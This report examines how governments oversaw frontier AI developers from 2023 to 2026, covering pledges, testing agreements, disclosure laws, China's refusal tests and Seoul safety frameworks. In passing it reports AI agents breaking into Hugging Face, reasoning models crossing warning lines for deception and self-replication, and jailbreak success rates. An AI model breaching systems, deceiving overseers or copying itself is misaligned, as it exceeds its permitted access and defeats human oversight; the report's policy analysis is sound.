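# Government oversight of frontier AI developers and its effects on safety work, 2023 to 2026

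## How governments influence AI developers, and how an effect on safety work can be shown

Government oversight of frontier AI developers covers what officials do to steer the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, also known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023 governments have made requests of them, collected pledges, signed testing agreements, attached conditions to contracts, passed disclosure laws and, in June 2026, issued a direct order. Officials usually give safety or national security as the reason. They fear that a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people running it. It is hard to tell whether these government actions have improved the companies' safety work.

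Safety work has five parts. Alignment research is work on making a model do what its developers and users intend, and on noticing when it does not. Dangerous-capability testing measures how much a model could help with tasks such as breaking into a network. Safeguards stop a released model from giving that help. Developers train the model to refuse, and they add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Security of model weights means guarding the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its refusals. Safety disclosure is what the company tells outsiders about safety, mainly in its safety framework (its policy on which capabilities trigger which protections) and in the system card, a report on tests and risks published with a new model.

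These parts can change independently. A company can publish longer reports while its alignment team shrinks, so anyone who claims that oversight improved safety should say which part improved. Some writers define the field more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the labs, also includes social harms such as addiction to AI.

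### From training to release

To build a frontier model, engineers run a learning algorithm over vast amounts of text, code and images, using many thousands of chips. They then train the resulting model further on tasks and examples of good behaviour.

Employees often use a model before its public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used internally first, and notes that a company may never release a model at all. One main use is automating AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Employees may also use a version with fewer restraints than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and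 internal systems that can run code and launch training runs.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in several stages. The company's safety overview of the model describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model of this kind from internal use. OpenAI also tested Astra's capabilities, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered stronger safeguards under the framework, both during development and before release. Staff and outside testers also tried to jailbreak the model by writing prompts to get past its safeguards.

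Outsiders often cannot tell who decides whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives low marks to one company that summarises its process as "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide" without enough detail on which bodies make the decisions. Release may also come in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organisations got Astra first, with paying customers and outside developers to follow within days.

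An official can require permission before training starts, demand reports on internal use, test the model before release, delay the release, or order a released model off the market. Release is the easiest stage to monitor because it is public, while internal use is not. Regulators in other industries step in earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies, which must send regulators their trial protocols and results before and during testing. An official who waits for an AI model's release may step in only after the developer has already been using the model to write the company's own code.

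### The instruments, from request to licence

The weakest instrument is a request, which an official may make by phone, in writing or in public. Americans call this jawboning, which SCOTUSblog defines as informal efforts by officials to persuade someone outside government to act. A company that refuses breaks no law, but it may lose the goodwill of an official who could influence investigations, export permits or contracts that matter to it.

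In a public pledge, several companies make the same promise at once, usually alongside a politician. A company that declines to sign looks worse than those that sign, and one that signs but later departs from the pledge faces embarrassment but usually no penalty for the departure itself. The companies also help write the pledge. Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and remarks that such commitments are voluntary because the labs designed them that way.

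Testing agreements give government evaluators direct access to a developer's models. The main American tester is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. When it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do without them, and some testing can take place in classified settings. Participation remained voluntary, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and the centre had no permanent basis in law. A company that refuses misses out on the evaluators' findings and perhaps some political goodwill.

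Governments also influence developers as customers, by making purchases conditional on a company's conduct. A company that refuses the conditions loses the contract and sometimes faces further penalties. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across government, that a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and that two lawsuits were still open in May. Purchasing conditions can therefore weaken safeguards, as this one would have, when the buyer wants fewer restrictions.

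A disclosure duty is a formal rule that legally requires a company to report information, and a company that refuses risks a penalty. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all bear on what developers must report about internal use. Such a law secures information, but a developer may be able to comply in full without changing any of its models.

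A withdrawal order targets a product. A company that defies it breaks the law and faces fines, court action or, under export law, prosecution. The US government took this approach with its export order of June 2026. Such powers are routine in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall an AI-based medical device, demand changes to its label, or withdraw its authorisation, as Rost describes.

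The licence is the strongest instrument because it makes a model unlawful until an official approves it, whereas a model subject only to orders is lawful until an official acts. Medical device makers, for example, must show the FDA evidence of safety and efficacy before they sell, and by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. A company that refuses to apply cannot lawfully sell its product, and one that applies must wait out any official delay.

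This ranking is by legal force, which is a poor guide to how much a developer would be harmed by refusing. A developer with large federal contracts may worry far more about losing them than about being fined for a late report.

### Persuasion and coercion in American law

For the weakest forms of government influence, the legal question is when a request amounts to an order. American courts have answered it mostly in cases about speech.

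The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them she was less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions so long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government suppression. Officials may criticise a view forcefully and urge others to shun those who hold it, but they may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress it, even through a third party.

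The test is whether Vullo's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider her words and tone, her authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences, and no single factor is decisive. A letter from a federal prosecutor is more likely to count as a threat than the same letter from an out-of-state school board. Offers of favours count too. The opinion quotes the government's lawyer as saying that the Constitution does not distinguish between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". Vullo could not defeat the claim by pointing out that some of the insurance was illegal. But the Court assumed the allegations were true in order to decide whether the suit could proceed, and did not find that the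 events had happened.

A month later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The officials had been blunt at times, and the White House had publicly raised the possibility of changes to antitrust law. The Court voted six to three to end the injunction against the officials. It did not rule on coercion because the plaintiffs lacked standing: they could not show a likely future injury traceable to the officials. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have held that the White House coerced Facebook into censoring at least one of the plaintiffs.

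How far this protects an AI developer is uncertain. Both cases concern speech, and neither settles whether a request to delay a model, or to test it for hacking skills, raises a First Amendment issue. A developer could prove that government pressure caused its decision more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because it knows why it acted. But it would still have to sue an official whose goodwill it may need.

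### How an intervention can help or harm

The simplest way for governments to help safety work is to require developers to put effort into it. A manager facing a launch date may cut a week of testing, and a rule with a penalty gives the testing team a reason to object. The danger is that the effort goes into paperwork. Brundage and colleagues, who want outside auditors to have deep access to the labs, say that one of the urgent problems their own scheme would have to solve is how to keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

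Officials can also give a company information it lacks. Government evaluators may know how foreign intelligence services attack networks, and can report the problems they find in time for the developer to fix them. CAISI describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its agreements. Information also reaches insurers, customers and other officials, who can then reward the more careful company.

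A lab that holds back a model for three months on its own may lose customers to rivals that do not wait. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of that disadvantage. Theorists have also made this argument using mathematical models of racing. A demand made of only one lab increases the disadvantage of being cautious.

Compliance can also reduce safety work, however, by taking up staff time. Few employees can judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, and if they also have to write the reports, they do fewer evaluations. Official priorities can narrow the research as well. Tom's Hardware describes CAISI's core work as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A lab that tests mainly what officials ask about may neglect other questions, such as whether the model deceives its overseers.

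Employees may write less down, or soften their wording, if a written finding can lead to an order or a lawsuit. This loss of candour is hard for outsiders to detect. A dispute can also end people's access to a model. A withdrawal order may end it for everyone, including independent safety researchers, and a purchasing ban ends it for government users. Disputes do not always cause such losses. For example, Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

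### Why cause is hard to show

All these effects are plausible, but they are hard to show because there are so few companies to compare. Tom's Hardware counted five major American frontier labs in May 2026, and by that count all five had testing agreements with the government, so no untested American rival was left for comparison. Chinese labs differ in too many other ways to be a useful comparison. Rost acknowledges the same weakness in his own six cases and offers his patterns as hypotheses. His weakest institutions oversee the most capable AI, and he cannot tell whether the AI's capability strains the institutions or whether they were badly designed.

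Most of the data comes from the companies. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give outsiders access to private information under individual contracts with unpublished terms, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of what the outsiders find. Their paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the first level, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth, which is not yet feasible. A disclosure law makes the problem worse in one way, because it produces more reports whether or not the work behind them has changed.

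Incidents make cause and effect even harder to establish, because the same event can alarm officials and executives in the same week. Both then act, and the timing makes one response look like the cause of the other.

The standard in *Murthy* is usable here, although the justices devised it for a different purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court wanted proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform acted on it, and asked what the platform would have done anyway. Facebook, for instance, had announced a wider COVID-19 misinformation policy in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. For an AI developer, good evidence would be a dated government request, an earlier internal plan, and a later change in testing, staffing or safeguards that departs from the plan. The evidence would be stronger if a lab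 that received no such request didn't make the change, or if the developer dropped the new practice once the pressure eased. A delayed release alone is weak evidence of an effect on safety work, because the company may use the extra time for something else.

OpenAI's late release of Astra is a good test of this standard. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 4 August, "weeks after rogue agents breached companies", the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Astra came out in September, some weeks late. The dates fit either the breach or the framework as the cause. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the delay came from the company's own pause after the breach and from extra time to make the launch safe.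 The article lists specific changes from the pause, including closer monitoring of agents and better isolated test environments. This account is more detailed than the case for the framework, but it is the company's description of its own caution. Outsiders also couldn't check what OpenAI was asked to do under the framework, because the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On this evidence, the breach is the better-supported cause of the delay. A dated request from officials for more tests on Astra, made before OpenAI changed its schedule, would be a reason to reconsider.

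## 2023: a ban in Italy, registration in China and pledges in Washington

The effects of Italy's action against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 are unusually easy to trace. The regulator issued an order, OpenAI changed its product within a month, and the changes matched the regulator's list almost item by item. Hardly any of them were safety work, though, because the law behind the order protects personal data. Later that year, China began to require tests of chatbots before public release. The White House collected pledges from American developers and then ordered those with the largest models to report to the government.

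### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after press reports of the fault. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The order temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). OpenAI could not run the chatbot without processing its users' data, so it blocked access from the country.

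Besides the leak, the Garante complained that OpenAI had not properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13. The Garante repeated these complaints in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), the decision in which it fined OpenAI.

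On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by 30 April. The terms, published in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, included a clear notice about data use, ways to object to it, correction or deletion of false personal information, and an age check. By 28 April, when it replied to the Garante, OpenAI had published a notice about training and a form through which Europeans could object or ask for deletion. It now relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in EU law that lets a company use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed, but children could lie. The Garante still welcomed the changes, ANSA (2023) reported, and ChatGPT was available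 again in Italy.

Age checks and a public information campaign had later deadlines. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, a certified outside company, to verify ages from an identity document or estimate them from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years. For the information campaign, OpenAI placed an interview and advertisements in Italian newspapers in May, but the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed on the campaign with it beforehand.

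Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the regulator with forcing OpenAI to adopt the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age check. The dates support that, although OpenAI had already drafted an assessment of its data protection risks in February, before the leak. The article's claim that European regulators also led OpenAI to establish itself in Europe is less convincing, because OpenAI said in court that it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

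The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*. A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later because of OpenAI's subsidiary.

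In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge decided only which country's regulator had authority and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU deals with one lead regulator. The Irish authority became OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case over. The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over violations that had ended before that date. The judge answered that officials would then have to settle the merits of a case to find out who was allowed to hear it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* complains that the system gives companies an incentive to set up in one favoured country.

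The urgent order led to changes in the product, but the fine never took effect. Regulators can still issue urgent orders after the ruling, since the judge noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need immediate protection. The Irish regulator acted similarly quickly in August 2024, asking the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok, xAI's chatbot, on European users' posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month.

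The gain for safety work was small. The age check is a safeguard for children, and the notices gave outsiders some information about training data. No condition required OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT could help someone write malware, or to guard its model weights. A data protection authority would have struggled to demand either, because its powers cover personal data, and an answer can be dangerous without containing personal data.

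### China's tests before public release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

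This registration works much like a licence, because providers wait for the regulator's approval before they open to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, once it had approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

The Interim Measures set no pass mark for the Article 17 assessment. TC260, a national standards committee, supplied one in early 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment. It covers training data, the people who label it and the model's behaviour. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows separate requirements for a keyword library and several banks of test questions.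 On 1 November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, replaced the document.

In the refusal test, according to a compliance summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the provider compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The provider also compiles at least 500 legitimate questions, some close to sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. This second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. A further bank of questions tests the model's answers across 31 categories of risk, and the provider must update its keyword library every week.

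The categories include incitement to subvert the state or break up the country, ethnic hatred, obscenity, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The 2024 document also urges providers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for models that help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. The Interim Measures exempt developers that do not offer their models to the Chinese public, so a company can use a powerful model internally without an assessment.

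A 95% refusal rate would be a poor standard for the most serious dangers, because a model can pass while answering one forbidden question in twenty, and someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking. The provider also writes its own test questions and has little reason to look for clever jailbreaks.

Chinese companies would have filtered political content even without the new rules, because older internet law already held platforms responsible for what they publish. The standard probably added regular measurement, especially of wrongful refusals, at companies of all sizes. It is doubtful that this work also protects against misuse. In September 2025 the American testers at CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI belongs to a rival government,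 and DeepSeek is one developer among hundreds, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in method.

Chinese developers have made separate promises about the risks that the standard leaves out, but no law requires them to keep these promises. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers pledged to publish safety frameworks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to do research on frontier safety and to red-team their models, which means having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour.

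In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and lower "yellow lines" for early warning. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models for risks including hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, though some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for deception or self-replication.

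In September 2025, DeepSeek published a safety evaluation that rated its R1 model as moderately safe on its own and much safer when a separate filter checked the conversation. A service registered in China needs such a filter, but anyone who downloads R1's weights can run the model without one. The Chinese rules therefore protect users of the official chatbot better than they protect the public from someone who runs a copy.

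By February 2026 there was still a similar split elsewhere between binding content rules and voluntary frontier-risk work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most risk management by AI companies remained voluntary. It counted 12 companies worldwide that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

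### The White House commitments and their audit

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. The signatories said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The companies' average scores for each commitment were as follows.

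| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and ways around safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Restrict access to weights and watch for threats from insiders | 17% or 23% |
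| Outside reporting of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Marking of AI content | Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and the protection of children, among other risks | 55% |
| Work on major problems | Support AI for purposes such as cancer detection, and public education about AI | 35% |

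The companies averaged 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Security of model weights was the weakest area. The average there is 17% if Palantir, a data analysis company, gets zero, as in the paper's abstract, and 23% if it gets full marks, as in the detailed scores. The lower figure fits the paper's text better, because Wang and colleagues write that only Anthropic had disclosed a programme against insider threats.

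The overall average is inflated because half of the companies make no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave these companies full credit for marking such content. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger named in the pledge.

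However, a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require publication. A company may guard its model weights well but publish little about how it does so, because the details would help a thief. The two people who scored each indicator also agreed only 76% of the time, partly because nobody had defined what it means to "protect children" or "empower" a safety team.

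The harder problem is that the scores don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023, four months before the pledge was announced. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' practices were already closer to the pledge. If they are right, signing early was mostly a sign that a company was already more careful.

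Some evidence suggests that the commitments had an effect. One was to join a forum for shared safety standards, and that same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It has since published technical reports partly meant to help members keep such promises, and its six members had the six highest scores. But the timing would also make sense if the companies had already planned the forum and were glad to count it toward their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, including whether it led them to change anything. The White House didn't ask for such a report in 2023, and nobody can now reconstruct one with confidence.

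### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden added a formal rule for the largest models through Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Critics objected that Congress had meant the law for defence supplies and emergencies, and had never voted to use it to regulate AI.

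The order's reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at models that companies had not yet built. The number of operations is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

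A developer above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack. It had to report who owned and held the model weights and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, including any on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or replicate itself. Companies had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed.

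In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports. That September the department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement after about a year.

The order applied earlier in development than most later American measures, because officials could learn of a large model while it was still in training. But it did not require developers to run any particular test or to hold back a model that tested poorly. The department did not publish the reports, and outsiders can't tell how many companies filed them or whether any official acted on one. The order may have prompted some developers to keep better records of their tests, but there is no public evidence that any of them ran a test because of it.

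### Whether the pledges shaped later rules

Defenders of the pledges reply that such an audit misses their effect. They argue that a pledge works slowly, by establishing what a responsible developer is supposed to do, and that lawmakers can then turn an accepted practice into a duty. Executive Order 14110 came three months after the first companies signed, and it required reports on red-teaming and on the security of model weights, both of which were in the pledge. Wang and colleagues also find weight security in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and in later American guidance. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, a few jurisdictions had begun to require some safety practices by law.

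Part of the resemblance probably arose because the leading developers were already red-teaming their models. Officials who wanted a realistic list of safety practices would have borrowed from those developers even without the White House pledges. A law that copies the best companies' practices also changes little at those companies. Any gain comes from developers such as the September 2023 signatories, which scored much lower and faced no penalty.

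The defenders' best evidence is the promise to share information with governments. In July 2023 the US government had no specialist body to receive it. It founded the US AI Safety Institute that November, alongside the executive order, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute. Every signatory had made the same promise, but Wang and colleagues credited only those two companies with sharing private information with the government, because of their agreements.

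## 2024: published safety frameworks and the first government tests of unreleased models

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to decide in advance which findings would make them hold a model back, and to publish their own limits by a fixed date. The White House pledges of 2023 had committed companies to look for dangers in their models, but not to set such limits. Later in 2024, British and American evaluators jointly tested two models before their public release.

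### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later, which brought the total to 20.

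*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each signatory to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk the company would consider intolerable without further protection, and explain how the company chose them. It also had to cover how the company would keep risks below the thresholds, secure unreleased model weights, and respond if a model reached a threshold. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection could reduce the risk enough.

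Signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would report publicly on how they kept these promises, and explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks. But a company could withhold commercially sensitive information, change its approach if it published its reasons, and judge for itself whether a model had reached a threshold.

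OpenAI's framework shows how a threshold works. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, quotes the framework's rules for biological and chemical weapons in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice with basic technical training real help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The company then may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. It rates a model "Critical" if, for instance, the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and safeguards must then be in place during development too.

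### Who published a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. The British government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

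By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had joined the original three. Some were late, including xAI, which had only a draft until August 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that published nothing, namely 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

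The Seoul pledge probably caused many of the new frameworks. Companies announced more than half of the 12 in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published frameworks. This comparison is imperfect because companies willing to sign may have been more likely to publish anyway. Still, the announcements in the deadline year are better evidence of an effect than anything the White House pledges produced. The effect was smallest at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks.

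### What the frameworks commit companies to

Six researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company's score on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

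Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's assessment with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | What SaferAI looked for | Median | Best company | Best text on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
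| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and checks that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, independent challenge, audit and openness | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

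The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50% on that criterion. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The Seoul text had stated that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but outsiders often can't do this when the wording is so loose.

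No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. Plans for controlling a model that acts against its developer's wishes had little detail and mostly described research still to be done. Seven companies made no provision for internal audit. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise. Meta, for example, will stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market might pass.

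SaferAI also found that some commitments had become weaker. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. The Seoul text allows developers to revise their frameworks, and they should do so as they learn from experience. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and 2026. But unless a developer lists its changes and explains them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

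Like the audit of the White House pledges, these scores can miss good practices that companies keep private, and a company that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it will score too high. The standard is also deliberately demanding, because airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop theirs. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI's ranking also depends partly on its choice to score only frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which considers more kinds of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

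Anthropic's lead is better supported, since the company also got the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers research and governance as well as frameworks. Mistral, one of the signatories without a framework, came last.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of when a developer has to report on a new model. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised under the White House pledges to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

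The card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google expanded it to 17 pages, TIME reported, and described "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

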